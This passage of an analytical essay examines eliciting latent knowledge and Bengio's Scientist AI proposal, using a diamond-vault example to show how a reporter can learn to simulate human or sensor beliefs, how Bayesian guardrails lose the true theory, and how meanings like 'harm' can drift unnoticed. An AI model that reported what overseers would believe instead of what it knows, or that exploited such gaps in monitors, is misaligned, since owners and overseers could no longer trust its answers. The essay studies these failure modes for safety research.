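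Neither rule identifies the true belief, though. The world model's own probability for the diamond is 0.49, and 0.74 mixes uncertainty about the diamond with uncertainty about the meaning of the word. Seeing both numbers and the assumptions behind each would help the owner more. The cautious rule happens to agree with the direct reporter here because the owner is too optimistic. If a prankster covered the camera with a picture of an empty pedestal, the owner would think the diamond had been stolen. The system would correctly infer that it was still there, but the cautious rule would give the owner's wrong answer.

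When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each reporter's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose someone opens the vault and finds the diamond missing. The direct reporter had given this a probability of 0.51 and the human simulator 0.02, so the direct reporter's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.02), or about 0.96. On another night with the same evidence, the averaged probability that the diamond is in the vault would be 0.51.

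Suppose instead that nobody opens the vault and the fooled owner writes "present", which the system treats as a fact about the diamond. The direct reporter had given "present" a probability of 0.49 and the human simulator 0.98. The direct reporter's weight falls to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.98), or about 0.33, and the averaged probability of "present" on the next such night rises to 0.82.

An inspection that found the diamond in place would have had the same effect as the owner's label, but over many nights inspections and labels lead to different results. If the direct reporter is well calibrated, inspectors will find the diamond missing about half the time. Each such finding multiplies the odds in the direct reporter's favor by 25, while each "present" only halves them. The fooled owner always writes "present", so every label halves the odds, and after ten labels Bayesian updating has reduced the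 direct reporter's weight to about one in a thousand and moved the rest to the wrong reporter.

If all the labels are correct and come from ordinary nights, the two reporters predict them equally well, so the weights stay at their prior values. With a prior weight of 1 percent on the direct reporter, the averaged answer would be about 0.975, and the owner would stay in bed. Averaging therefore helps only if the prior gives the direct reporter substantial weight. Bengio and colleagues ask for a similar property, which they call *semantic coverage*. A predictor has it if it confidently excludes the intended reading of a statement only when the data deductively warrant that, and so represents any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. They assume that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage, and support this with informal arguments rather than a proof.

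### Cautious bounds

Where a mistake would be catastrophic, one might not want a hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent to count for only 1 percent. In the 2024 post, Bengio proposes that an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm. The correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts harm, the correct one doesn't either. In practice the system would search for a hypothesis *H* for which

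$$P(H,\ \text{harm}\mid \text{action, context, data})$$

exceeds a threshold. With equal weights in the vault, this probability is about 0.25 for theft under the direct reporter and 0.01 under the human simulator. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore raise the alarm.

The argument works only if the correct hypothesis starts with a reasonable prior weight. Bengio would represent hypotheses as computer programs and give a program of *L* bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so that a correct explanation of moderate length keeps some of the prior weight. He also assumes that the data are genuine and "not consistently erroneous", since otherwise the posterior could favor completely wrong conclusions. This second assumption excludes the learnable errors that favor the human simulator.

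*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into theorems. A *theory* is a full probability distribution over the observations, and the learner has a finite or countable list of theories that includes the true one. The simpler result assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories make the same predictions about them. The posterior then converges on the true theory. From some point on, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

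The other result allows the data to change over time and depend on one another, as they would for a deployed system. If the true theory generates the data, then one divided by its posterior weight cannot rise on average. Such a quantity has at most a probability *δ* of ever growing by a factor of 1/*δ*. So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below *δ* times its prior weight.

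The learner can use this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. This combined weight is at most 1. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior weight of the truth, the true theory therefore stays on the list, and

$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{\text{theories kept}} P(\text{harm}\mid \text{theory})$$

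holds at every step with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In the vault, with a prior weight of 0.5 on the direct reporter and *δ* = 0.01, any *α* just under 0.005 will do. The list then contains both reporters, and the bound on the probability of theft is 0.51.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss two theories that closely resemble the two reporters. In one theory the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other it is 1 when someone or something has *recorded* harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weight stays at its prior value. Bengio and colleagues write that one should not expect the theory about actual harm to outweigh the other, even if the records contain no mistakes. When the recording fails, the data match the theory about recorded harm, so the theory about actual harm loses weight, perhaps dramatically.

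They do see a way to use the cautious list here. With a small enough *α*, the list very probably contains both theories until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. This improves on averaging, but it depends on the records having been sound until then. If the owner's labels enter the vault's data as facts, then after eight nights of wrong "present" labels, the direct reporter's weight is about 0.004, it drops off the list, and the bound falls to 0.02. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the true theory generates the data, and these data came from the owner.

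A small experiment in the same paper illustrates the tradeoff between caution and reward. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent kept a posterior over 1,024 possible reward patterns, and each guardrail was tested in 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices. With *α* near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With *α* near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true pattern was always among the 1,024, and harm was a function of rewards that the agent could see. The experiment therefore didn't test whether caution helps when recorded harm differs from actual harm.

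There would be far too many real hypotheses about the world to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the posterior. Bengio considers the most serious danger to be a *missing mode*, a hypothesis with a high true posterior that the network treats as implausible. Drawing samples from the network won't expose the gap, because it almost never produces the missing hypothesis. If the direct reading of "diamond" were missing in this way, the cautious rule would not take it into account. Bengio suggests deliberately exploring hypotheses that the network disfavors, and giving it every theory that people have written down, so that it could miss only theories that people also miss. The vault's hardest thefts might well be among the things people miss. The oracle paper also lists feasible inference as an open problem, along with excessive caution and the risk that an agent learns to exploit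 the risk estimator's errors.

### Is building the model already the hard part?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes checking an AI's actions against a world model and a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable. A commenter on an online post about the paper argued that such plans assume the difficult step, which is building a capable world model from which people can read the latent variables they care about. Anyone who could do that, the commenter said, would already have solved the elicitation problem, and the Bayesian machinery would add little.

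A defender of the approach agreed that if developers train a black box to predict raw sensor data and then try to extract latent variables from it, they probably do have to solve elicitation or interpretability, and was not optimistic about that. But people and language models might instead write the world model themselves, in a form that is readable from the start. Or developers might train a network to predict the required latent variables directly, in settings where they know the true values, and then use it only in similar situations.

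The critic replied that this last option depends on how the network generalizes. People can always train a model to say whether a diamond is in a vault on the examples they can label. The defender's restriction to familiar situations answers the objection, but it also excludes the disagreement cases, which are the ones where people wanted the system's knowledge.

They also disagreed about how much a world model has to cover. The critic doubted that a model much less capable than the AI it checks could catch anything that ordinary tools miss. The defender thought narrow, detailed models could be enough, such as a model of the human body that could show whether a new chemical is safe to swallow. The body model could leave out much of a drug-designing AI's knowledge and still be a useful check. This seems right for questions that people can isolate from the rest of the world and test independently,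 but narrow models would help less with a vault where the AI may invent a kind of theft that nobody has modeled.

The two disagreed less about the Bayesian part than they first seemed to. Both accepted that a Bayesian learner with the same built-in preferences as a neural network would, in the limit, behave much like a large collection of separately trained networks. If most networks pick up a misleading pattern, most of the posterior weight will fall on models with that pattern too. The defender listed possible advantages, such as a prior that people can read and reprogram, but called them speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyze. The vault illustration is similarly speculative because it assumes equal weights. A prior that reliably gave the direct reporter half the weight would already be a large part of a solution.

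### When the system's concepts differ from ours

So far we have assumed that the model has a variable for the diamond, even if the label "diamond" might be attached to a different variable. A model that learns its own concepts may have no variable for the diamond at all. Friedl and colleagues leave this case out of their theorems.

A mismatch between the system's concepts and a person's can produce wrong answers even without human simulation. Suppose the system represents the vault as an arrangement of atoms, and the reporter translates "the diamond is present" as "a carbon crystal of this size and shape is on the pedestal". This translation gives the right answer until a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect synthetic copy. The reporter still outputs "present", which is correct under its translation. It isn't predicting what the owner would believe, and its answer would be the same if the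 owner had watched the swap. But the owner was asking about the original stone. Many translations into atoms give the same answers on ordinary nights, so a sharper posterior over the atoms doesn't show which one is right.

Two arguments suggest that a Bayesian system would favor concepts people already use. Bengio points out that a theory from human science can have a very short description, in effect a reference to the right encyclopedia entry, while a novel theory has to spell out its new concepts. Bengio and colleagues add that a system with limited computing power would also come to rely on the more approximate concepts of chemistry and biology, as human scientists did, because quantum physics covers molecules in principle but the calculations are infeasible for large ones.

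Data can outweigh this preference. If an unfamiliar concept takes 30 more bits to describe than a familiar one, its prior probability is about a billion times lower. But if it improves predictions by only a hundredth of a bit per record, it makes up the difference after 3,000 records. The prior therefore keeps human concepts in use only where they predict about as well as any alternative, and an advanced system would be most valuable where other concepts predict better. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues allow that, as a last resort, the system's "theory" of some narrow matter could be the parameters of a specialized predictor. Those parameters would be no more readable than any other network's.

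In the 2024 post, Bengio also proposes training the system to prefer hypotheses that it can convert into ordinary language and back with little error. This tests whether the words carry the information the system needs. It wouldn't show that a human reader understands the words the same way, because a system could consistently use "diamond" for the carbon crystal in both directions. In the 2026 account, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network may also have internal representations that no statement in the system's language expresses. They write that the elicitation problem is "not fully resolved", but argue that their safety guarantees don't need a full solution.

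Bayesian averaging can at least keep several translations under consideration, as it did with the two reporters. On the night of the synthetic copy, a system that gave weight to both "this kind of crystal" and "this particular stone" would return a middling probability, and the owner could ask why. Choosing between the two would require knowing what the owner meant by the question, so the system would need a good model of the owner.

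## Can truth be inferred as the hidden cause of what people say?

Facts influence what people say. A jeweler who calls a stone a diamond, for example, has usually examined it. It should therefore be possible to infer the facts from many statements, even though each is fallible. Scientist AI would have to learn most of what it knows this way, since most of its data would be text and only a small part would be measurements or proofs.

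### Rating judges without an answer key

Statisticians have long worked on a smaller version of this problem. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where several people judge the same items, sometimes disagree, and nobody knows the right answers. Their example was anesthetists assessing whether patients were fit for a general anesthetic. The model assumes that each patient has a hidden true label and each anesthetist has a set of error rates. An algorithm starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate how often each anesthetist errs. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to the more accurate anesthetists, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Researchers have since used similar models to combine the work of paid online annotators, and some versions also estimate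 how hard each item is.

It may seem strange that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers. Agreement makes it possible, as a simple case shows. Suppose half the stones in a large batch are genuine diamonds, and jeweler *i* is right about either kind of stone with probability *aᵢ*. If the jewelers err independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=a_i a_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

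Write *bᵢ* for 2*aᵢ* − 1 and *cᵢⱼ* for 2*P*(agree) − 1. The equation then becomes *cᵢⱼ* = *bᵢbⱼ*, and three jewelers give three such equations, so

$$b_1^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

If each pair agrees on 68 percent of the stones, every *c* is 0.36 and each *b* is either 0.6 or −0.6. The jewelers are all right either 80 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time. We can't tell which from the reports, because three jewelers who usually picked the wrong word would agree just as often. Statisticians rule out the second case by assuming that judges do better than chance.

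The independence assumption matters more. It means that, for a stone of a given kind, a jeweler is no more or less likely to make a mistake if another jeweler has made the same one.

### Five jewelers and one certificate

Suppose the owner of the vault is considering buying a stone that has a 0.5 probability of being genuine. Five jewelers, each 80 percent accurate, examine it independently, and all five call it genuine. Each report is four times as likely for a genuine stone as for a fake, so together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The probability that the stone is genuine rises to 0.999.

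Now suppose that all five read the same laboratory certificate and repeated its finding without examining the stone. Such certificates are right 90 percent of the time. The five reports then carry no more information than the one certificate, so the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90.

The owner then measures how well the stone conducts heat, and the result is 19 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine stone. Dividing the odds that the stone is genuine by 19 gives about 54 to 1 if the jewelers worked independently, and about 0.47 to 1 if they copied the certificate.

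| Where the five reports came from | After the reports | After the heat measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent examinations, each 80% accurate | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| One certificate, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| One certificate, mistaken for five independent examinations | 0.99998 | 0.9997 |

The bottom row shows what happens if someone knows that each jeweler is right 90 percent of the time but doesn't know about the certificate. The calculation counts the same evidence five times, and the owner buys a stone that is probably fake.

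An algorithm that learns accuracy from agreement does even worse. Jewelers who copy one certificate never disagree, so every *c* is 1 and the algorithm estimates that all five are infallible. Suppose, more realistically, that each jeweler misreads the certificate 5 percent of the time. Each pair then agrees on 90.5 percent of the stones, and the algorithm estimates that each jeweler is 95 percent accurate. That is their accuracy in reporting the certificate, but their accuracy about the stones is only 86 percent. Their errors are independent given what the certificate says, but not given what the stone is. The algorithm has therefore correctly inferred a hidden variable that explains the reports, but that variable is what the certificate says, and the user is wrong to label it "genuine".

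This is a human-simulator answer produced by arithmetic alone. A statistician who suspects copying can use a model with correlated errors, but needs some way to learn which sources depend on one another, and on what.

### Different models, the same text

A better model would have separate variables for the stone and the certificate. Let *t* be what the stone is, *b* what the certificate says, and *r₁* to *r₅* the five reports. The stone affects the certificate and the certificate affects the reports, so the probability of any set of reports is

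$$P(r_1,\ldots,r_5)=\sum_b P(b)\prod_{i=1}^{5}P(r_i\mid b),\qquad P(b)=\sum_t P(t)\,P(b\mid t)$$

This formula depends on the stone only through *P(b)*, the share of certificates marked "genuine". If half the stones are genuine and the laboratory is right about either kind with probability *q*, that share is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is one half for any value of *q*.

Models in which the laboratory is right 99 percent of the time, is right 90 percent of the time, or tosses a coin therefore give the same probability to every possible collection of reports, however many stones it covers. Bayesian updating on more reports would never change the models' relative weights. Yet if the jewelers copy accurately and call a stone genuine, the three models give probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50 that it is genuine.

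Another model has no variable for the stone, and its variable *named* "the stone is genuine" does what the certificate does in the other models. It predicts the reports equally well and answers with near certainty. We can't tell from such reports how often a belief that everyone shares is wrong, or even whether the model distinguishes the belief from the fact. Heat measurements would help, since the models predict different numbers of failures among stones with good reports.

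Real text is much more varied than five repetitions of a certificate, and the case for Scientist AI depends on that variety.

### How Scientist AI would record what people say

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., latest version July 2026) describes a step called *epistemic contextualization*, which turns raw data into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as an observation becomes a communication act. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls the process a "truthification pipeline" because every record it produces is supposed to be true, even when the quoted claim isn't.

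The paper's example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record contains only the fact that this claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate, latent variable. The same treatment works for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the statement that Yoshua uttered "Hello!" can be true.

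This avoids the mistake of recording the vault owner's opinion as an observation of the diamond. For the stone, the dataset would contain five records, each stating that a particular jeweler called it genuine on a particular day. If all five letters quote the same certificate number, a good model can also learn from this detail that they aren't independent. An annotator model that sees only the five votes cannot. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to use such details to judge how reliable each source is. They don't cite the annotator models, although both approaches face the same problem with shared errors.

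The design adds an *Explainer* to keep the system from merely predicting what people say. This trained network proposes latent statements that might explain a record or help answer a question. For a record that a jeweler called a stone genuine, it might propose "the jeweler relied on a certificate" or "the seller paid the jeweler". The predictor, rather than the Explainer, assigns each statement a probability.

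Requirement 4.6 adds that whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the latent statements must include a statement that the claim is true. For the jeweler's letter, "the stone is genuine" must be on the list, even if the Explainer wouldn't have proposed it. The predictor then gets a training signal about that statement from how well it helps explain the letter, although no record confirms it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that the network has to assign the claim a probability, but doesn't have to treat it as true. He compared the system to a psychologist who hears a strange claim and asks what led the person to make it.

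The Explainer also helps when the system answers questions. Suppose one jeweler has called the stone genuine, and the predictor assigns a 25 percent probability that the jeweler examined the stone and a 75 percent probability that the jeweler copied a certificate. The stone has a 0.80 probability of being genuine if the jeweler examined it and 0.90 if the jeweler copied a certificate. The system samples explanations many times and averages the results to get about 0.88. It can also show the user the explanations it sampled.

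Requirement 4.6 ensures that a variable named "the stone is genuine" exists, but not that the model uses it as intended. The variable might influence the certificate, as it should, or it might take the certificate's place and follow whatever the jewelers say. It might also have no effect on anything, in which case the certificate would explain all the letters and the probability that the stone is genuine would stay at its prior value of 0.5. All three arrangements fit the letters equally well. Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions to get the intended one.

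### Do facts explain statements better than beliefs do?

Assumption 4.10, *factual latent dominance*, is that with enough data, the causal models with the most posterior weight will typically include latent factual variables that are central to explaining the data. "Factual" here describes any property of the world other than a communication act. The paper gives several informal arguments for the assumption.

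One argument for inferring truth from statements is that facts cause beliefs and beliefs cause statements, so a model that includes the facts should predict the statements better than a model that treats the statements as basic. Including a common cause does improve the prediction. If the five jewelers' reports had no common cause and each jeweler said "genuine" half the time, all five would agree on only one stone in 16. When they copy the certificate accurately, they always agree, so adding a common cause improves the prediction by a factor of 16, or 4 bits, for every stone. But the certificate alone accounts for all of this improvement, so adding the stone as a cause of the certificate doesn't improve the prediction further.

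The definition of "factual" is also too broad. The jewelers' *belief* that the stone is genuine is a property of the world, not a communication act, so it counts as factual. Bengio and colleagues list agents' beliefs among the unobservable things the system would assign probabilities to. A model that explained all human writing by what people believe, without reference to whether they are right, would therefore satisfy Assumption 4.10 as written. Ruling out a human simulator requires the stronger claim that the truth of what people assert, not just some factual variable, plays the central part.

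The argument from unity comes closer to supporting that stronger claim. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can explain statements in many contexts, while a model without the fact has to account for each context separately. The same could be true of the stones. Suppose the laboratory has certified 10,000 stones as genuine, 1,000 of them wrongly. Owners later post complaints about 30 percent of the fakes and 1 percent of the genuine stones. Insurers, who have no contact with those owners, send letters questioning the same percentages of each kind.

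There will be about 390 complaints and 390 letters. A model that represented only the certificates would treat complaints and letters as unrelated and predict that about 15 stones would have both. About 91 would have both, because complaints and letters are both much more common for fakes. A model with a variable for what the stone really is predicts this overlap, which improves its predictions over the whole batch by about 150 bits. That would outweigh any extra complexity that takes fewer than 150 bits to describe. The model would also give a stone with both a complaint and a letter only a 1 percent chance of being genuine, regardless of its certificate.

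All the data in this example are text, so text alone can favor the truth over a shared belief when the fact influences what people write by at least two routes that bypass the belief.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even if many people called the Earth flat, the system would not believe them, because the explanation that better fits everything else known about the planet is that these people belong to a group with a false belief. Sailors' logs and flight schedules, for example, depend on the Earth's shape independently of what flat-Earthers believe. This is among the easiest cases for inferring truth from what people say, because few questions have left so much independent written evidence.

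The vault is a much harder case. On the night of the fake screen, the owner's log, the guard's report and the insurer's file all depend on the same video. Unless someone discovers the theft, nothing people write about that night depends on whether the diamond is still there, so a variable for the diamond doesn't help the model predict those records. The same is true of a fault that every engineer overlooks and that has never caused a crash. Disagreement cases will often be like this, since people tend to correct a shared mistake once its consequences show up in several places.

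However, Scientist AI wouldn't have to learn what "the diamond is in the vault" means from that night alone. Owners have discovered other thefts, sometimes after being fooled for weeks, and have written about them. A system that learned from those cases how thefts, videos and owners' beliefs are related might apply what it learned to a theft that nobody has discovered. This seems to me the most promising reading of the argument, but the outcome would then depend on how the system generalizes.

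The extra routes may not be independent either. If the owners and insurers had all read the same rumor about a bad batch of stones, complaints and letters would occur together whether or not the stones were fake, and the variable that explained the overlap would be the rumor. A rumor is a plausible explanation for two routes, but 50 unrelated routes would require many rumors that all happened to agree, and a single fact would usually be simpler. An assumption that a whole culture shares could still affect all 50.

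The paper's remaining argument is that facts constrain one another in a way that assertions don't. One person can say that the stone is genuine and another that it is fake, and the records of both statements are true, but the stone can't be both. Settling one fact therefore affects the probabilities of many others. These constraints help when people contradict one another, but they help less when people share a coherent mistake, because beliefs also constrain one another. People who think the stone is genuine also think it will scratch glass and is worth more than a piece of zircon. If the system confused "genuine" with "certified genuine", nearly all of these connections would still hold.

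### Would "genuine" mean genuine?

Under Assumption 4.11, *adequate natural language semantics*, the predictor will, with enough contextualized data and computation, have semantic coverage for the kinds of statements that matter, and so will not rule out their intended reading.

Part of the support comes from existing language models, which plainly handle meaning well in many respects. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could keep this ability because it can still be used for ordinary next-word prediction. For any unfinished sentence, one can write a statement that the next word is "diamond", another that it is "ring", and so on, and ask for the probability of each. They call this an engineering requirement that they have not verified experimentally. They also concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual variable refers to what it should.

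*Semantic anchoring* provides the rest of the support. A variable named "the stone is genuine" has to fit paraphrases and translations of the sentence, statements that follow from it or contradict it, measurements, and claims by many authors in different periods, all at once. The same words name both the fact and what the jeweler asserted, so learning one shared meaning for both is the most compact way to represent the data. A variable with a different hidden meaning would need a longer description and would have to make up for the added length by predicting the data better.

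This argument assumes that the intended reading is the shorter one, but for the five jewelers it is longer. It needs a variable for the stone, a variable for the certificate and an error rate connecting them, while the unintended reading needs only one variable that the jewelers follow. Requirement 4.6 may even strengthen the bias toward the unintended reading. It requires a variable for "the stone is genuine" but not one for the certificate, so the most compact model of the letters uses the required variable to represent what the certificate says.

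A large and varied dataset could instead favor the intended meaning. The system needs a general account of how people come to be wrong, because its data include lies, outdated textbooks and claims that the Earth is flat. Once it has that account, allowing for a mistaken belief about one more stone should take only a few extra bits. I don't know which effect would be larger, and the paper doesn't measure either. The answer probably varies by subject, and the intended meaning probably does best where the data contain many corrected mistakes.

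Giving the fact and the assertion a shared meaning keeps the system's use of words close to ordinary use, which is what we want from paraphrases and translations. But it also lets regularities in what people *assert* about stones, including their predictable errors, influence the variable for what stones *are*.

Bengio and colleagues describe both assumptions as unproven premises that any real implementation should test, for example by reading samples from the Explainer or by checking how answers change when only the form of a question switches from "is it true that" to "did someone say that".

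### Objections and replies

The paper anticipates the objection that contextualization takes sides in philosophy, because it seems to require that contested moral and political claims be either true or false. It replies that people who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true at all can still agree on whether a given person said it. If there are moral truths, the system may not find them, and the accuracy argument covers only claims with a determinate truth value.

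This is a reasonable reply about records, but Requirement 4.6 brings back part of the problem. The system has to create a truth variable for each claim that someone asserts, so something must first decide whether a sentence asserts a claim. The paper treats "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference, even though it is phrased as a claim. The decision would be harder for a sentence about miasma, or about whether a company is treating its workers fairly, and whoever made it would shape what the system can have beliefs about.

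Another objection is that factual observations are rare outside mathematics and the formal sciences. A system trained on the factual form mostly through proofs and program outputs might not apply it correctly to a question about psychology. The main reply is Requirement 4.6, which trains the system to assign probabilities to factual statements in every field where people make claims. Observations from medical studies and replicated experiments also provide some direct training. But in a field with no observations, as in the example of the five jewelers, the only feedback is how well the variable helps to predict what people say.

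The paper claims partial progress on eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours that earlier work on the problem assumed a network's latent variables are anonymous, so nobody knows where in the network to look for a given belief. Naming the variables in English avoids part of that difficulty, and he expects the compositional structure of language to carry meaning over to sentences the system has never seen. He said questions in natural language would get honest answers.

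English names make it much easier to know what to ask, but they help less with the human-simulator problem, since the reporter in the 2021 report also answered questions in English. In Scientist AI, Assumption 4.11 ties the word "diamond" to the diamond rather than to the owner's opinion of it.

Bengio and colleagues add an argument from consistency. The system must state the latent statements behind an answer, and their probabilities affect the result. If it gave a plausible rationale that didn't support its conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalize that. This should make it harder for a system to hide a scheme behind a pleasant explanation. But a human simulator doesn't need a false rationale. Asked why the stone is genuine, it could answer that a respected laboratory certified it and that five jewelers agree. Both statements are true and support the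 conclusion, but neither would reveal that the system uses "genuine" to mean "certified".

Bengio said in his 2025 talk that the system might know things it doesn't tell us, but that its confident answers would be trustworthy, given enough data and computing power. This is an informal version of epistemic caution, and it depends on the words in the question still having their intended meaning.

### When meanings drift

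An audience member at that talk asked which part of the program was most likely to be difficult. Bengio said it was the meaning of the latent variables, which might "somehow" drift into something else. He said he had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking for it with evaluations that compare the system's understanding of a variable with that of an ordinary language model.

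Such a comparison would catch gross failures, such as "diamond" coming to mean any shiny object. It is less suited to catching the drift discussed here, because ordinary language models are trained largely to predict the same human writing. If "the stone is genuine" had drifted toward meaning "experts say the stone is genuine", a language model might well use the phrase the same way, and the comparison would miss the drift.

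In an appendix to the paper, Bengio and colleagues consider how drift would affect the safety argument. They argue that isolated errors of meaning, like isolated errors of prediction, are tolerable because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction, and such coordination is extremely rare. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose replies a Scientist AI predictor has to approve. Severely harming 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each, would require the predictor to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If one percent of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

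The paper says clearly that the one percent is made up and that its theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, independence can matter a lot. The five jewelers' reports gave odds of 1,024 to 1 when they were independent and 9 to 1 when they had a common source. If "this reply harms the user" had drifted toward "an observer would call this reply harmful", the predictor would tend to approve every reply whose harm observers can't see. A single change in meaning would cause all of these errors, so they wouldn't require 10,000 separate coincidences.

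Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic collapse of meaning toward harm would be dangerous, but they argue that few predictors with a given level of error would have this defect and that nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm. The second point is sound, but drift toward human opinion could happen without such a reward, because human opinion predicts the text as well as the facts do.

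Like epistemic caution, the theorem uses the ideal posterior as its standard, so it would not identify a problem with a predictor that matched a posterior in which "harm" had the wrong meaning. The paper sets aside the separate question of whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant hazards. When the meaning of a statement is poorly anchored, the authors want the system to express uncertainty or abstain. That would be the right behavior if the system could tell that the anchoring was poor, but it has little basis for telling when its only evidence is five jewelers who all agree.

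### What remains to be built and tested

LawZero has not published a finished method for sorting records into communication acts and observations. The paper specifies only the requirements that contextualization must meet and states that it does not provide a completed algorithm.

Recording a statement as a communication act has a very different effect from recording it as a factual observation. Treating the laboratory's certificate as a communication act gives the stone a 0.90 probability of being genuine, which the heat measurement lowers to 0.32. Treating it as a factual observation that the stone is genuine raises the probability to 1, and no later measurement can lower it. A designer could defend either choice, because a certificate reports the result of a measurement. The paper's definitions favor recording the instrument's reading as an observation and the laboratory's verdict as a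 communication act, but someone has to make this distinction for millions of documents.

The paper doesn't always draw this distinction strictly. It gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although astronomers inferred this from many observations rather than measuring it directly. Elsewhere it says that the system should treat published scientific theories as communication acts. The example is harmless because the claim is true, but it shows how easily a well-established belief can enter the data as an observation. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and propose handling them with data-quality checks and more abstention. As with the jewelers, the rarity of the errors is less reassuring if they have a common cause.

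A prototype would probably be less strict. The interviewer from 80,000 Hours suggested that developers could use existing language models to label who said what and compile a starting set of facts that 99.9 percent of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, and added that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a rough system. Near-universal agreement is a convenient test and may do little damage in a first prototype, but it can also admit false beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as "the Sun orbits the Earth" a few centuries ago.

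Bengio also described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wanted to run. One would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch on contextualized data. The other would continue training a capable existing model with the new objective. Continued training would be much cheaper, but the formal guarantees would not apply to the resulting model because they assume that training starts from random weights. Both experiments would aim to show that honesty improves without a loss of ability. The July 2026 paper reports no results from such experiments and leaves Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11 untested. Public skepticism about the project has focused on whether a predictor of this kind could compete with AI agents that act for themselves, not on these assumptions.

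## What do measurements, proofs and outcomes add?

The vault's owner measured how well a stone conducted heat, and that one reading changed the odds in a way that more letters copied from the same certificate could not. Measurements, program outputs and proofs are the records that Bengio and colleagues accept as facts. Developers can also train a system on forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. A labeler's false belief doesn't change any of these signals, so training on them doesn't reward a reporter for copying that belief. But training still rewards the best prediction of the signal, which can differ from the fact even when nobody's opinion affected it.

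### Predicting the sensor

An instrument reading shows what state a device was in at a given time. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the system learns of the fault. If training checked its answers against that gauge, the best-scoring answer is still "no wind". If training checked them against another station, the best-scoring answer is based on the usual chance of wind, the temperature and the rainfall. While the gauge worked, both kinds of training rewarded much the same answers.

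The same thing can happen in the vault. Suppose the owner stops labeling videos and trains the reporter on a scale under the pedestal instead. On the night of the fake screen, the system's probability that the diamond is there is 0.49. Suppose also that a thief who puts up a screen leaves a counterweight on the scale 80 percent of the time. The probability that the scale shows the full weight is then

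$$0.49 + 0.51\times 0.8 \approx 0.90$$

A reporter that predicts the scale's reading will answer 0.90, whatever the owner would have believed. Tampering replaces human error as the source of wrong answers. If nights with a counterweight are labeled "diamond present" in the training data, this reporter, a sensor simulator, scores better than the direct reporter, just as the human simulator did when the owner made predictable mistakes. Researchers have since built a benchmark for this failure, which they call measurement tampering.

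The scale is still an improvement on the owner's 0.98. If only one thief in ten thought of the counterweight, the sensor simulator would answer 0.54, close to the direct reporter. How much a sensor helps depends on how often it misreads without anyone noticing, and that rate can change once a capable system starts looking for plans that produce good readings.

More sensors make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors, perhaps with cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to depend on them. The sensors may fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more of them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

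A cleverer idea is to show labelers, before they answer, readings from some sensors that the system never has to predict. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises the worry that training would produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and then what a person would conclude from them. The post claims only that this could happen and does not estimate how likely it is.

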